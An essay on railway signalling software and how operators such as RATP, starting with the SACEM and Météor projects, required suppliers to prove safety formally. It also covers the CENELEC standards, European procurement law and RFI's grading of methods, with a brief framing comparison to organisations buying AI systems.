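# How railway operators required formal proof from signalling suppliers, and whether AI buyers could do the same

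## Signalling software, formal proof and the people involved in buying it

Railway signalling is the equipment that keeps trains from colliding and from derailing at points, the movable rails that steer a train from one track to another. Most modern signalling runs on software, and a mistake in that software can kill people. Suppliers mainly look for such mistakes by testing. Some railway operators have asked for more than testing, above all RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro. RATP has made suppliers prove mathematically that their software is safe, or has run the proof itself before accepting a delivery. It started with the SACEM train protection system on a suburban line in the 1980s and the driverless Météor metro line in the 1990s. Organisations that buy AI systems are in a similar position, because they depend on software that somebody else wrote and whose behaviour testing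 can only sample.

### What the signalling does

An interlocking controls the points and signals in one area, such as a station. It shows a train a proceed signal only after moving the points along the train's route to the right position and locking them there. Once the train has passed, it releases the track for other trains. While it works correctly, two trains cannot hold conflicting routes and points cannot move under a train. *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues, 2026) dates the first mechanical interlockings to 1843, the first built from electrical relays to 1929 and the first computer-based ones to 1978. The supplier of a computer-based interlocking usually writes general software once and adapts it to each site with configuration data, such as the track layout or a table of permitted routes, and either the software or the data can contain a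 dangerous mistake.

Automatic train protection (ATP) can stop a train when the driver passes a red signal or takes a curve too fast, which an interlocking cannot do. Equipment on the train receives the permitted speed and how far ahead the train may travel, calculates a braking curve from them, and applies the emergency brake if the train exceeds the curve. Most of the accidents ATP prevents are rear-end collisions and derailments from excess speed.

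Communications-based train control (CBTC), used mainly on busy metro lines, works by radio and includes an ATP function. Each train determines its own position and reports it to a computer beside the track, the zone controller, which sends back a limit that the train may not pass. Older equipment detects only that a train is somewhere within a fixed section of track, so other trains must be kept out of the whole section. With CBTC, the gap can move with the train, so trains can run closer together. But safety then depends on a calculated position. If the software places a train further along the line than it really is, the train behind gets a limit that is too far ahead.

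Chartier (2007), in *RATP safety approach for railway signalling systems*, called signalling the main protection against collision and derailment. The crude fallback he gave is to stop all the trains and cut the traction power.

### Why testing samples and proof does not

To explain the weakness of testing, *Applications of formal methods, modelling and testing strategies for safe software development*, by Fantechi, Ferrari and Gnesi, treats a program as a function from a set D of possible inputs to a set of results. A test is a subset T of D, and the program passes if it gives the expected result for every member of T. A pass shows that the program is correct only when T = D, and D is nearly always far too large for that. A single decision in the code that depends on thirty separate true-or-false conditions has 2³⁰ combinations, which is more than a billion. Testers therefore choose values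 at the boundaries, one case from each class of similar inputs, or enough cases to run every branch of the code. These methods can find faults but cannot show that none remain. Interlockings are harder still to test because the right response to an input depends on what happened before it, so testers have to sample sequences of events as well as single ones.

Formal proof is a mathematical demonstration, checked by software, that a model or program has a stated property in every case the model allows. Haxthausen (2010), in *An Introduction to Formal Methods for the Development of Safety-critical Applications*, a report for the Danish railway authority, gave about the smallest useful example. Two signals guard the entries to two conflicting routes. Let S1 be true when the first signal shows "go" and S2 true when the second one does. The safety property is then

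always(¬(S1 ∧ S2))

or, in words: in every state that the system can reach, the two signals do not both show "go". A tester would set up a number of situations and look at the signals. A proof has to rule out every reachable state that breaks the formula, including the ones nobody thought of setting up.

The guarantee covers only the model and the property that was proved. Haxthausen distinguishes verification, which checks whether the product meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether the specification describes the right problem. A proof settles the first. If an engineer forgot to write down a property, or assumed something about trains or staff that is not true on the line, the software can be provably correct and the railway still unsafe. CENELEC, the European body that writes the electrotechnical standards for railways, is more pessimistic about software in general.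 In the introduction to its current standard, it says that nobody knows how to prove moderately complex safety-related software free of faults, particularly faults of specification and design. Read strictly, this is compatible with what RATP does, since proving some chosen properties is less than proving that the software has no faults.

**The B method**, which Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced in the early 1990s, is a way of writing software and proving it correct in parallel. An engineer first restates the written requirements as an abstract mathematical model, which consists of data, properties that the data must always have, and operations that change the data. One such property might be that no two trains hold the same stretch of track. The engineer then rewrites the model in stages, for instance replacing an abstract set of trains with an array, until it is close enough to a program for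 a tool to translate it into code. At each stage a tool generates "proof obligations", the statements that must be true for every operation to preserve the properties and for the new version to do only what the previous one allowed. Chartier equated proving all of them with exhaustive testing. Engineers still have to test the finished system's functions, because no proof covers the step from the written requirements to the first model. The method suits sequential code and does not cover interrupts, real-time behaviour or operating-system kernels.

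In **model checking**, a tool automatically explores the states of a system described as having a finite number of them. It either confirms that a required property holds or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of events leading to a violation that an engineer can replay. Nobody has to construct the proof by hand, but large systems are difficult to check because each extra on/off element doubles the number of possible states. According to ter Beek and colleagues, the early applications covered only small railway networks or fragments of them. Later tools, which can prove a property without visiting every state, made it possible to check real stations.

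**Retrospective proof** (RATP calls it "a posteriori" proof), unlike the B method, begins after the supplier has written the software by its usual means. Someone translates the program and its configuration data into a model, adds the safety properties and runs a proof tool, often a model checker, on the result. This difference in timing matters more to a buyer than the mathematics, because a supplier cannot apply the B method to finished software without rewriting it, so the operator has to ask for it before design begins. Retrospective proof can wait until delivery, and the operator can carry it out itself if the supplier hands over the software in a form that the operator's tools can read.

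### What the European standards require

CENELEC's standard for signalling software was EN 50128, with editions in 2001 and 2011, until EN 50716 replaced it in 2023. The deadline for withdrawing conflicting national standards passed on 30 October 2026, but software developed under any version of EN 50128 may still count as compliant. Both standards use safety integrity levels (SILs). The level depends on how much harm a failure could do, and it determines which techniques developers must use. Interlockings belong at SIL 4, the highest level. EN 50716 has identical requirements for SIL 3 and SIL 4.

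The standard grades each technique at each level. "M" means mandatory. "HR" means highly recommended, so a supplier may leave the technique out but must record its reasons for using something else. "R" is a weaker recommendation. Whether the standard requires suppliers to use formal proof depends on which grade it gives proof.

Accounts differ on whether CENELEC's *Railway applications* required formal methods. Ter Beek and colleagues, who use the term for mathematically rigorous specification and verification, write in one place that the 2001 edition made them mandatory at the highest safety levels, and in another that the standards strongly recommend them. Haxthausen, writing while the 2001 edition was in force, told the Danish authority that suppliers seeking certification at the highest levels were "expected to use formal methods". The 2001 edition contained a binding annex of criteria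 for choosing among techniques, and ter Beek and colleagues say the 2011 edition confirmed its recommendation of formal methods. The 2011 edition graded them "highly recommended" (HR), not mandatory. Boulanger's *Validation and Verification of METEOR safety software* reproduces tables from its final draft. For the requirements specification at safety integrity levels (SIL) 3 and 4, formal methods, modelling, structured methodology and decision tables are all graded HR, and the supplier must select "one or more". For design, the approved combination includes either formal methods or modelling.

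CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023) removed the separate entry for formal methods from those two tables. It lists formal methods as one of ten highly recommended kinds of modelling, alongside data-flow diagrams and sequence diagrams, and a supplier needs to use only one of the ten. Formal proof has its own entry at two later stages.

| Stage of the work at SIL 3 and 4 (2023) | Place of formal techniques | What a supplier may do instead |
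|---|---|---|
| Requirements specification | One kind of modelling (HR) | Another kind of modelling, a structured methodology or decision tables |
| Design and coding | One kind of modelling (HR) | Another kind of modelling |
| Analysis and testing of components | Formal proof (HR) | Static analysis |
| Preparation of configuration data | Formal proof of the data (HR) | For example, tabular specification, functional testing, checklists and design reviews |

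For components at SIL 3 and 4, shown in the third row, CENELEC approves two combinations of techniques. Both include dynamic testing (running the program), which is mandatory, and a measure of how much of the code the tests exercised. One adds formal proof, and the other adds static analysis. Static analysis means examining the code or design without running it, and the listed techniques include walkthroughs and design reviews by people. CENELEC gives formal proof even less weight for configuration data, where it is graded HR but appears in neither of the two approved combinations.

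If a supplier uses an approved combination of techniques, it need not justify leaving out the others. The assessor "shall accept" the combination as valid and check only that the supplier applied it correctly. A supplier can therefore deliver SIL 4 software that fully conforms to the standard without ever having proved a theorem. The recommendation gave formal proof some legitimacy, which probably helped the people who wanted to use it, but the standard alone did not require anyone to do so.

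The same document grades artificial intelligence and machine learning "not recommended" in software architecture from SIL 1 upwards, so anyone who uses them must record why. A draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), would add guidance to clear up misunderstandings about these provisions without changing the fundamental technical requirements.

It is not surprising that the standard is permissive, given how such documents are written. Fantechi and colleagues describe a negotiation between manufacturers who want low development costs, certifiers who put safety ahead of cost, and railway operators who want a balance of the two. A new edition takes around ten years. A text that all three groups must accept, and that has to last that long, was unlikely to require every manufacturer to use formal proof.

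### Who does what in a purchase

The operator decides what it needs, writes the requirements, pays, and runs the system after accepting it. On main lines the operator is often an infrastructure manager, which owns the track but not the trains. The supplier designs the system and writes the software. It also does most of the checking, through testers, verifiers and a validator, who approves or refuses the software's release. At SIL 3 and 4 the validator must not report to the project manager, so that the decision to release the software is not made to meet a deadline.

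An independent assessor then judges whether the software meets its requirements and is fit for its purpose. Under CENELEC's 2023 rules, either the supplier or the customer may appoint the assessor, who may even work for one of them but must be organisationally separate from the project team. Finally, the safety authority authorises the system to operate.

An operator that wants proof cannot count on the assessor to insist on it, because the assessor has to accept the approved alternatives. The operator's main way to require proof is the contract. CENELEC said in 2001 that the standard did not deal with commercial matters, which "should be addressed as an essential part of any contractual agreement".

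The obvious reason for an operator to require formal proof is the risk of an accident. The passengers are on its trains, and it will have to answer for a collision whichever company wrote the code. Manufacturers care about accidents too, but Fantechi and colleagues describe that concern as a commercial fear of losing clients.

Another reason is how long the software stays in use. Boulanger, listing the practical difficulties of meeting EN 50128 with formal methods, asks what information a company must keep if it wants to maintain its software for 40 years. Few of the original engineers will still be there by then. If the company has kept a list of precisely stated safety properties, later engineers can check each new version against it.

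Changing a signalling system is also expensive. A railway that moves a set of points or adds a platform has to alter its signalling, and under the 2023 standard each modification needs an impact analysis, then renewed validation, testing and assessment to the extent that the SIL requires. New sites are expensive too. Chartier reported that RATP and the supplier both had to test every site configuration of a computer interlocking heavily, because they could not otherwise be sure that the general rules were safe with that particular layout. RATP considered formal proof partly to save money by reducing this testing at the next sites.

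Proof also costs money. Chartier concluded that formal methods cut testing drastically, but that their users needed to give more attention to cost and to the skills required. A supplier without the tools and trained staff has to pay for them before its first proof, while bidding against competitors who are legally allowed to skip proof. Much of the saving comes later, at further sites and with each alteration, and a good part of it goes to the operator.

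## Deciding to require proof: the SACEM and Météor projects in Paris

In the late 1970s, line A of the RER, the regional railway that runs through Paris, was the most crowded line in the city. Trains ran two and a half minutes apart and could not safely run closer together with conventional signals. RATP and SNCF, the French national railway, ordered a computerised ATP system called SACEM to cut the interval to two minutes. The line could then carry 25% more passengers, and Paris would not have to build another one. No earlier French railway system had used software in a safety-critical role, so RATP had no established way of approving SACEM, and it was sceptical of formal proof at first.

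### SACEM and the faults that testing missed

*25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) gives RATP's account. Site tests showed unsafe behaviour after validation of the software had ended. A few software experts, including Jean-Raymond Abrial, then tried to prove the finished program safe without tools. They fixed safety faults that the test campaigns had missed. Bonvoisin adds that SACEM has shown no unsafe behaviour in the 26 years since.

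RATP's engineers disagree about how many faults there were. *Formal methods for Safety Assessment of Critical Software at RATP* (Dmitrieva, 2014) counts 10 unsafe bugs that the test-based process had missed. The talk accompanying Bonvoisin's 2016 paper, *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, gives about 20 "unsafe scenarios". *B* (Pelhate, 2001) reports about 20 design and coding errors, and a one-year delay to the start of service. The counts may differ because only half of the 20 were dangerous, but Bonvoisin calls them all unsafe, and none of the three sources describes the individual faults.

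An older account differs on who introduced proof and when, which matters more than the count. For *An International Survey of Industrial Applications of Formal Methods* (1993), Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston interviewed engineers from RATP and from GEC Alsthom, the lead supplier, in April 1992. In their version, the supplier introduced proof, years before the site tests. Pierre Chapront, deputy technical director of GEC Alsthom's signalling business, said the decision had been his. He thought safety required testing the new system exhaustively, which was impossible, so around 1980 he began reading the research literature and came across the work of the computer scientist C.A.R. Hoare.

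In Hoare's method, an engineer writes down what must be true before each procedure in a program runs and what should be true afterwards. The engineer then proves that if the first statement is true, the second will be true after the code runs. GEC Alsthom's staff wrote these statements by hand. They found the work very cumbersome, but it uncovered bugs, some of them safety-critical.

A proof of this kind depends heavily on the statements. Dehbonei and Mejia (1994), in *Formal development of software in railways safety critical systems*, give a typical safety property for train protection:

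current_speed > maximum_allowed_speed ⇒ emergency_brake = TRUE

An engineer can forget such a property, or make the subtler mistake of working out the statements from the code, which proves only that the code does what it does. RATP worried that the supplier was copying code into the validation, so it required Abrial's new B method on top of the Hoare proofs to "validate the validation", as Craigen and colleagues put it. A team of ten, some of them from RATP and SNCF, wrote a new formal specification and refined it towards the code. They also worked upwards from the existing statements until the two efforts met, and found 15 to 20 differences.

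This is probably the same exercise that RATP's engineers describe. The numbers are close, and although they call the notation Z rather than B, Abrial originated both. If so, the faults had got through both the tests and a first round of proof. They came to light when a second group wrote down what the software was supposed to do without starting from the code. A buyer who hears only RATP's short version could easily conclude that any proof is enough.

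Proof was also only one of several checks. RATP's validation included 600 operating scenarios, simulation, fault analysis and tests on the track. Its team found many anomalies in the specification by testing, mostly in how the system should behave when part of it had failed. Formal proof and respecification took 54% of the validation effort, and testing took 46%. GEC Alsthom saved nothing on testing. RATP called the experience eye-opening and valued the combination of formal methods with prototypes, simulation and tests.

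### Paying for the tool and imposing the method

RATP made its next, much bigger decision while planning Météor, now line 14, a new metro line with driverless trains. It wanted the supplier to write the software in B from the start, whereas the experts on SACEM had modelled a finished program by hand. Dehbonei and Mejia, who worked for GEC Alsthom, had concluded from SACEM that industry could not consider using B without proper tools.

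GEC Alsthom had built its own tools and had tried B on three smaller systems: a train protection system for Calcutta of about 3,000 lines of code, an interlocking of the same size, and a speed control system for SNCF of about 19,000 lines. Météor would be several times larger than all three combined. RATP therefore had some evidence that the method worked in industry, but none from a system as large as Météor.

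In 1993 RATP began funding the conversion of GEC Alsthom's prototype into an industrial product, Atelier B. SNCF, the French transport research institute INRETS, GEC Alsthom and the software company Steria joined the programme. In *The big picture* (2021), Atelier B's present owner, ClearSy, puts the programme at 3 million euros over five years. Lecomte, who works for ClearSy, writes in *Applying a Formal Method in Industry* (2009) that RATP alone put in several million. He says funding the prototype was initially "a one-man decision", for a tool that would help build software responsible for millions of passengers a year.

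The motive for requiring proof is slightly uncertain. ClearSy's slides begin with a "failure" on line D of the Lyon metro, where the automatic pilot had budget and schedule problems and was finished only in 1992. Valancogne (2012), in *Method B for the specification and realization of proven software*, points instead to the "difficult experience" of SACEM. RATP's engineers also start with SACEM, and their explanation is more natural because they had lived through its year of delay. The problems in Lyon would only have strengthened the case for proof.

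Once work on the tool had begun, RATP required Matra Transport International, Météor's supplier, to use B for the train protection software. Bonvoisin dates this to 1995. Dmitrieva says that RATP "forces" its supplier in this period, which procurement law would later prevent. Matra had some familiarity with the method because it had belonged to the consortium that built SACEM.

Requiring proof also created work for RATP, which by Lecomte's account ended up with almost more people checking the development process and its documents than the supplier had engineers writing the software. Some of them checked the proof tool itself, because nobody had developed Atelier B formally and a mistake in its theorem prover could have let a false proof through. Outside experts examined the prover, and engineers built a second one, on a different principle, to check most of the mathematical rules the first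 relied on. A committee proved the remaining rules by hand. The engineers then wrote a third, very small prover to check the second. Lecomte concedes that this took a lot of time and resources, but RATP could reuse the result, and later projects needed no special effort of this kind.

### What Météor produced

Line 14 opened on 15 October 1998 with seven stations on 7.2 kilometres of track. Its 19 trains could run 85 seconds apart. The control system had to handle both driverless trains and trains with drivers. It divided the work between computers on the trains, computers for each section of track and one for the whole line.

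The safety-critical software consisted of 1,150 B components, the modules of the mathematical model, with about 115,000 lines of B. The tool generated 27,800 proof obligations from these, and Matra's engineers proved all of them. An automatic translator turned the lowest level of the model into 86,000 lines of the programming language Ada. Bonvoisin's talk gives the figure as 150,000 lines, probably because it includes the data. Boulanger gives 150,000 as the total for the generated code and the data together.

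Matra dropped the unit tests, which exercise each procedure separately, and most or all of the integration tests, which check that the modules work together. Dehbonei and Mejia explain that unit tests are unnecessary because the proof obligations cover every path through a procedure and every value of its variables, which tests could only sample. When one module calls another, another proof obligation covers whether the call respects the conditions set by the second module. Functional tests are still necessary. So are tests of connections to software written without B, which Pelhate includes in his diagram of the process. Dmitrieva, by contrast, says without qualification that Météor got rid of unit and integration tests.

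ClearSy's engineers wrote that nobody had detected a bug in the software after the proofs, whether in functional validation, in integration, on site or in service. Lecomte reported in *Formal Methods in Safety-Critical Railway Systems* (2007) that the software was still at version 1.0, and he repeated this in 2009. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that it had not needed modification since it went into service. Claude Hennebert of RATP was slightly more cautious in 1998, calling the software "almost perfect the first time", a remark reprinted in CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024).

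RATP found rather more in its own checks. Its policy was to validate safety software a second time, using different methods from the supplier's. For Météor, its team built 23 models of the safety functions in another modelling language and ran more than 5,000 tests on a simulated line. Boulanger reported in 2000 that this work had produced 400 safety criticisms of the specifications and found 110 anomalies in the safety-critical software, across three versions in three applications. Matra corrected all the safety-critical anomalies before the last version. RATP also used a tool that worked backwards from the software's configuration data to the original description of the line, and it revealed "a great many errors".

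The 110 anomalies are hard to reconcile with the claim that no bug turned up after the proofs. They may date from versions that Matra had not finished proving. Or the code may have correctly followed a specification that was wrong, which someone at ClearSy might not count as a bug. Boulanger gives no breakdown that would show which explanation is right. Dmitrieva makes the most defensible claim, that the software was safe at "first shot" in the sense that RATP needed no further release after commissioning. That is still an unusually good result. But RATP had tested the software thousands of times after Matra proved it, so a buyer cannot infer how it would have performed on proof alone.

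### Does the record show that proof was the cause?

Almost everything known about these projects comes from people with a stake in them. RATP's engineers had committed their employer to the method, GEC Alsthom hoped to use it as a safety argument in export markets, and ClearSy sells Atelier B. Craigen and colleagues were outsiders funded by American and Canadian government bodies, but they specialised in formal methods and relied on interviews with the same people, who also reviewed drafts. These interests don't make the accounts false, and RATP's own staff reported the less flattering details, such as the year's delay and the 110 anomalies.

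A more serious difficulty is that nobody built a version of Météor without B for comparison, and SACEM and Météor differed in much more than the method. By the time of Météor, RATP had a decade's experience of safety-critical software, a large team of checkers, and a supplier that had worked on SACEM. Any of these could have improved the software.

The long service without a fault is weaker evidence than it looks. If dangerous failures happen at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt), which falls to 5% when t is about 3/λ. If all 19 of Météor's trains ran 20 hours a day from the opening until Lecomte's report in 2009, they ran for about 1.5 million train-hours. At the usual 95% confidence, a clean record over that time rules out only rates above roughly two failures per million hours. Signalling engineers work with much lower rates. Chartier gives a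 theoretical 10⁻⁹ per hour for SACEM's kind of hardware, including its data transmission, which is about 2,000 times lower. A single train would have to run continuously for some 340,000 years to demonstrate a rate like that.

SACEM's service record is as clean as Météor's and ten years longer, yet its developers did not write it in B. The experts proved parts of it afterwards, covering only the main functions. If the two service records show anything about method, they support careful proof combined with heavy testing, but they give no particular reason to prefer development in B over retrospective proof.

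SACEM also had a new protection against hardware failures, which a proof about source code could not provide. It ran on a coded processor, in which every piece of data carries a check code along with its value. A wrong calculation, an out-of-date value in memory or a jump to the wrong place in the program makes the check code invalid, and the hardware then puts the system into a safe state. A separate tool calculates the program's correct signature in advance, so the check also catches compiler errors. Chartier treats the coded processor as the answer to hardware errors and formal methods as the answer to software faults.

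The best evidence is the SACEM respecification, because it compares methods on the same program. The supplier had already tested the software and applied Hoare's method to it, yet the respecification found between 10 and 20 more faults. But one cannot separate the effect of the mathematics from that of the people. Ten specialists, including the inventor of the method they used, spent a long time asking what the software was supposed to do, and they might have caught some of the faults with an ordinary written specification. RATP's staff did tell Craigen and colleagues that the formality helped them keep the specification coherent. That is plausible, because a contradiction is easier to overlook in prose than in a formula that a proof depends on.

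There is little evidence on cost. Pelhate reported that software written in B costs about the same as software developed and validated by classical methods, with higher quality and safety. He also reported that Matra had adopted B for all its projects, including parts with no safety role, so the company probably did not find the method prohibitively expensive. But Pelhate compared only software costs, and a buyer starting from scratch would also have to pay for a tool, the work of checking it, and the checkers' salaries.

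### Laprie's study for RATP

By the mid-2000s RATP had reason to ask whether formal proof was still necessary. Signalling suppliers had adopted SCADE, a graphical design tool that generates code automatically but did not require proof. Chartier noted that SCADE reduced development costs and made it easier for software engineers and other specialists to understand each other. RATP commissioned Jean-Claude Laprie, a French researcher on the reliability of computer systems, to study whether a supplier could demonstrate the same level of safety without a mathematically formal approach.

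Laprie (2007), in *Safety Demonstration and Software Development*, started from the premise that nobody can measure the failure rate of safety-critical software well enough to quantify its safety. The arithmetic for Météor shows why. The argument for safety therefore has to rest on how the supplier developed the software and on the design of the whole system. Laprie compared RATP's approach with those of other safety-critical industries, reviewed alternative ways of developing such software, and examined the assumptions behind RATP's method. He recommended that RATP continue with formal development.

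This was Laprie's expert comparison, with no new experiment, and RATP both paid for it and had already invested 20 years in the approach he recommended. His recommendation also covers only RATP, whose tools, staff and suppliers' experience made carrying on relatively cheap. An operator without these could accept all his reasoning about measurement and still decide that it could not afford to begin. The first step of that reasoning matters to any buyer, though, because it rules out the easiest alternative, which is to ask the supplier for a failure rate and check it in tests.

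### What to settle before requiring proof

RATP worked out many of its answers as it went along. A buyer considering the same requirement can ask the questions earlier.

- **What must never happen, and who will write it down?** Lecomte notes that a requirement of two or three lines can become a full page of mathematics, and that checking one against the other takes specialists, who make mistakes. He mentions a metro autopilot that could not stop a train at a platform because of a specification error.
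- **Which parts of the system can a proof cover?** On SACEM the engineers used simulation for the real-time constraints and checked the coded processor only by testing. The buyer needs a list of what falls outside the proof and a different kind of evidence for each item.
- **Is it early enough?** If the supplier already has a product, the buyer is really choosing retrospective proof, and should plan time to repair what it finds.
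- **Will the opening date give way, or the proof?** SACEM started service a year late. On SNCF's speed control system, GEC Alsthom sacrificed part of the proof to meet its deadlines. The buyer should decide which it would accept before the pressure begins.
- **Who will use the tools again?** RATP had partners to share the cost of Atelier B and more lines to automate. Siemens, which took over Matra's business, later built a tool that does much of the refinement semi-automatically, and Lecomte says this brought the cost down to that of software with no safety role. Someone buying a single system would see little of that saving.
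- **Which other checks can stop?** Matra had a reason for dropping unit tests, and it applied only to code that the tool had generated from a proved model. RATP kept its own functional tests and its checks on the data, and both found errors.
- **How will the buyer know whether proof was worth it?** For every fault, the buyer can record when it appeared, how serious it was, and whether a proof, a test or somebody reading the specification found it. With such a record, RATP could have explained the 110 anomalies and the difference between 10 unsafe bugs and 20. It costs little to keep from the first day, and is nearly impossible to reconstruct twenty years later.

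## Writing the requirement into a tender

An operator that requires proof must state this in its tender documents, which suppliers use to prepare and price their bids. The wording must be precise enough for bidders to work out what the proof will cost them. It must also withstand a court challenge, since a supplier that loses a large contract may look for a flaw in the documents. An operator can write the requirement in four main ways, and can combine them.

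| Wording | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| "Use the B method" | The operator knows what it will receive and can prepare its staff and tools | Suppliers without the method drop out, and the operator needs a legal justification |
| "Use the B method or an equivalent" | More suppliers can bid, and B sets the standard to match | Operator and bidder can disagree about what is equivalent |
| "Prove these safety properties by any method" | The operator asks for the result it wants, and suppliers keep their own way of working | The operator has to write the properties, and nobody proves one that it forgot |
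| "Build to this formal specification" | Several suppliers can make compatible products from one text | The operator pays for the specification and answers for its mistakes |

RATP named the B method for Météor. By the early 2000s it was naming B and accepting an equivalent.

### Why RATP stopped insisting on B

When RATP began renewing the older metro lines at the start of the 2000s, only two signalling suppliers, Alstom and Siemens, used B. Bonvoisin writes that European competition rules for public purchasing therefore prevented RATP from requiring B in a tender. Dmitrieva writes that requiring formal methods of any kind would have favoured some suppliers, so RATP could only encourage proof.

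The law at the time was Directive 93/38/EEC, and an annex names RATP among the buyers that had to follow it. Article 18 banned specifications that mentioned "a particular process" and had the effect of favouring or eliminating certain companies, unless those specifications were "indispensable for the subject of the contract".

RATP was probably right not to name B in the tender, because naming it would have favoured the two companies that already used it. RATP would also have struggled to call B indispensable, because the European software standard accepted other techniques and SACEM's developers had written their software without it.

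The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had already decided a similar software case, *Commission of the European Communities v Kingdom of the Netherlands* (1995). A Dutch public buyer had asked for a weather station that ran the UNIX operating system, without adding "or equivalent". The Dutch government argued that the whole trade recognised UNIX as a technical specification. The Court disagreed, because UNIX was the name of a specific make, and naming it alone could deter companies with similar systems. The Court also rejected the defence that the European Commission, which had brought the case, had specified UNIX in a later tender of its own. B is a published method, not a make, so the judgment doesn't settle whether RATP could name it. But a bidder could have argued that naming B alone would deter companies with similar methods.

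But the directive dates from 1993, two years before RATP imposed B on Matra, and neither Bonvoisin nor Dmitrieva explains why the rule became an obstacle only later. RATP may have already chosen Matra when it imposed the method, which would have left no competing bidder to complain.

The text gives less support to Dmitrieva's broader reading. Under Article 18, buyers could add whatever requirements they needed to complete a European standard, and had to prefer performance requirements to design descriptions. Requiring a supplier to rule out certain dangerous states by any method it chooses is close to a performance requirement. Alstom and Siemens would still have met it more easily than their competitors, but any strict requirement is easier for some bidders than others.

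The present law gives a buyer who wants proof slightly more freedom. Under *Article 60 Technical specifications* of Directive 2014/25/EU, a tender may refer to a specific method of production if the method is linked to the subject of the contract and proportionate to the contract's value and objectives. The ban on naming a process now applies only to one that "characterises the products or services provided by a specific economic operator", which hardly describes a published method that competing companies use. French Business Law's *Article R2111-7 of the French Public procurement code* is stricter because it has no such limit. It bars a tender from mentioning any particular manufacturing method if doing so is likely to favour certain companies, unless the subject of the contract justifies it.

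The CJEU also interprets the exceptions narrowly. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), its DYKA Plastics judgment means that a buyer may not, in principle, ask for "pipes made of vitrified clay or concrete". In April 2026 the Court ruled on a case in which a maker of single-unit surgical robots had challenged a Romanian hospital's tender for a modular one. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Court clarifies technical specification rules* (2026) explains that, under this ruling, a buyer may leave out "or equivalent" only if the need for a particular type of product follows "inevitably" from the subject of the contract. The buyer need not publish its reasons with the tender, but De Bandt's *The EU Court of Justice confirms and clarifies the principles* advises recording them internally beforehand. Both cases arose under the parallel directive for ordinary public authorities, whose wording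 on this point is very similar. An operator that names B today would be wise to add "or equivalent" and to record why it wants proof.

### What RATP's equivalence clause left open

In its new clause, RATP asked bidders to prove the required safety level with B, or with another method of "equivalent proving capacity (to be demonstrated by the tenderer)". Making bidders show equivalence suited RATP, which did not have to show that an unfamiliar method was inadequate.

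The clause is much less clear about what counts as equivalent. If "proving capacity" means the ability to establish a property in every possible case, only another formal method could qualify. If it means the ability to show that software has reached its safety level, a supplier could argue that testing was enough, because EN 50128 accepted processes based on testing even at SIL 4. Bonvoisin gives the clause in English, but RATP presumably wrote it in French. The French word *preuve* can mean either a mathematical proof or evidence in general, which may have added to the confusion.

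In procurement law, the buyer judges equivalence, although the wording Bonvoisin quotes does not specify this. A disappointed bidder can go to court. Under Directive 2004/17/EC, which followed the 1993 directive, a bidder had to prove equivalence "to the satisfaction of the contracting entity", and the buyer had to give its reasons for a rejection on request. The 2014 directive omits the quoted phrase. In practice, the operator needs people who can follow a bidder's technical argument and explain in writing where it fails. Under Article 62 (*Test reports, certification and other means of proof*), the operator may also ask for a report or certificate from an outside assessment body. A certificate helps only if that body assessed what the method can prove, not just the supplier's quality procedures.

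The CJEU later held, in *VAR Srl and Azienda Trasporti Milanesi SpA (ATM) v Iveco Orecchia SpA* (2018), that a bidder offering equivalent products must prove equivalence in its bid. Milan's transport operator wanted about 2,200 kinds of spare part for its Iveco buses and trolleybuses, original or equivalent. Its tender documents let the winner supply certificates of equivalence with the first delivery. VAR won, and its only competitor, which sold the original parts, sued. The court reasoned that if bidders could prove equivalence after the award, the buyer would not be assessing all the bids under the same conditions.

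This is awkward for signalling because the software usually doesn't exist yet, or not in the form the line needs, so a bidder can show only what its method can do. The tender documents should therefore ask for evidence about the method with the bid and proof of the software with the delivery. RATP's clause, at least in the part Bonvoisin quotes, doesn't separate the two requests.

Some suppliers responded to the clause by choosing SCADE or Petri nets, which are diagrams for modelling events that can happen in parallel. Bonvoisin calls both semi-formal, meaning they use mathematical models but do not include proof. He attributes the suppliers' choice to procurement law and to the standard, which only recommends formal methods and accepts testing.

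He does not explain how these suppliers satisfied a clause requiring equivalent proving capacity. RATP may have accepted a loose reading of the clause, or may have doubted that it could defend a strict one. RATP did not get the proofs it wanted through the clause, and it began giving suppliers tools to prove software they had developed in their own way. A stricter clause might have produced more proofs and fewer bidders, though the published accounts don't show how many would have dropped out.

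### RFI's grading of methods in advance

An operator can avoid arguing about equivalence with each bidder by deciding beforehand which methods are good enough for which systems. The Italian infrastructure manager Rete Ferroviaria Italiana (RFI) tried this in the early 2000s with researchers from Politecnico di Milano. They wrote procurement rules for safety-critical signalling software, covering every stage from the first requirements to acceptance, and tried not to favour any tool vendor.

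The rules classed each system by criticality (its SIL), complexity (low, medium or high, as decided by RFI) and timing. For timing, they distinguished systems with no particular time constraints, systems that depended only on the order of events, and systems that had to act within exact time limits. The class determined how thoroughly the supplier had to check its requirements specification, on a scale from informal reading, through automatic consistency checks and simulation, to proof of general properties. At the strictest level, the supplier had to use at least two techniques of different kinds and measure how much of the specification they covered. RFI recommended proof for demanding systems but, given the state of the art, did not make it mandatory.

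RFI and the researchers then graded nine methods against these classes. The grades for six of them show how the system worked.

| Method | SIL 1 and 2 | SIL 3 and 4 | High complexity | Exact time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Statecharts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only "acceptable" at SIL 3 and 4 |
| SDL | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but only "acceptable" at SIL 3 and 4 |
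| SCADE | Yes | No, for lack of mature tools | Yes | Yes, but only "acceptable" at SIL 3 and 4 |
| Petri nets | Yes | No | No | Yes, but only "acceptable" at SIL 3 and 4 |
| Z | Yes | No, for lack of mature tools | No, for lack of mature tools | No |

By these grades, RFI would have advised against both SCADE and Petri nets for an interlocking, although RATP's suppliers were choosing them at about the same time. But the grades measured how well a method served for specifying a system and checking the specification. Statecharts and SDL are graphical notations for describing how a system reacts to events, and a supplier could use either at SIL 4, simulate the specification and then write the code by ordinary means. The grades removed much of the uncertainty in RATP's clause but did not ensure that the software was proved. Several of the refusals reflected the tools then available, so the grades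 would need updating, and RFI planned to revise them periodically.

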